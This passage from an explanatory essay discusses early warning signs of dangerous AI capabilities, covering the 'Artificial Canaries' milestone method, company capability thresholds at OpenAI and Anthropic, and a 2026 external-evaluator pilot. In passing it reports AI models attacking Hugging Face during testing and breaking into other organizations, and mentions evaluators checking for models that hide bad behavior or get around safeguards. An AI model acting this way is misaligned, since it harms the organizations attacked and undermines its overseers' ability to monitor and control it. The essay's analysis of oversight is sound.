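*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for finding earlier signs. Researchers ask a varied group of experts what today's systems lack, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw arrows between milestones to show which ones make others easier. Finally, the researchers look for a milestone that has many outgoing arrows or lies on the only route to something important. Progress on such a milestone should come before progress on much else.

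They tried this on high-level machine intelligence, using interviews with 25 experts. Their candidates were flexible memory, the ability to separate a situation into reusable parts, and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as another person's intentions. They drew the map's arrows themselves instead of asking the experts, so they present it only as an illustration. It would also be hard to say when any of the three abilities appeared, because each can be present to some degree.

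The method seems more useful for narrower dangers. In another illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that automated accounts were bad at manipulating voters because people noticed they were talking to a machine. If so, better language skills would be the canary. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-written material was sometimes as persuasive as human writing in experiments. Election officials who had tracked AI's language skills would have had a reason to prepare before anyone measured the effect on voters.

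Such warning signs will sometimes be wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone think it is better to watch a few unnecessary milestones than to miss an important one, which is sensible if no one does more than watch. They also warn that developers could use a good map of milestones to choose what to work on next, which would speed up the progress the map was meant to monitor.

The method also assumes that some time passes between a milestone and its consequences. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that one advance could sometimes unlock the rest very quickly, and suggest adding time estimates to the arrows. The 2024 tests suggest these estimates would be useful. An arrow from "can exploit flaws on practice websites" to "can run most of a spying campaign" would have needed a label of 19 months, and a planner who saw it could have decided then whether that was long enough.

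### Thresholds in company policies

Developers have built something like an early warning sign into their own rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open up new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

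Grace's account of fire alarms suggests why such rules might help. She thinks an alarm gives cautious people an objective reason to do what they already wanted to do. An engineer who might look timid asking for a delay because a model feels dangerous could instead point to a threshold the company adopted a year earlier.

OpenAI's thresholds did affect releases. It limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The thresholds did less to address dangers inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release. A "Critical" rating requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI did not give a model that rating until seven weeks after the attack, too late for the requirement to help.

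A company can also change its thresholds or what it does when they are crossed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

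Anthropic weakened its promise as the capabilities it was meant to address came closer. A serious argument for the change is that if the most cautious company stops alone, less careful companies may build the most powerful systems. But a promise that applies only when a company is well ahead will not apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic still paused some of its work that August, so a company can stop without having promised to. But it paused after its models had broken into other organizations, and a threshold is meant to make a company stop earlier.

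Until recently, the companies mostly judged for themselves whether a model had crossed a threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models are hiding bad behavior or getting around safeguards. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons. If a model first becomes dangerous outside those periods, the groups will still depend on OpenAI to tell them.
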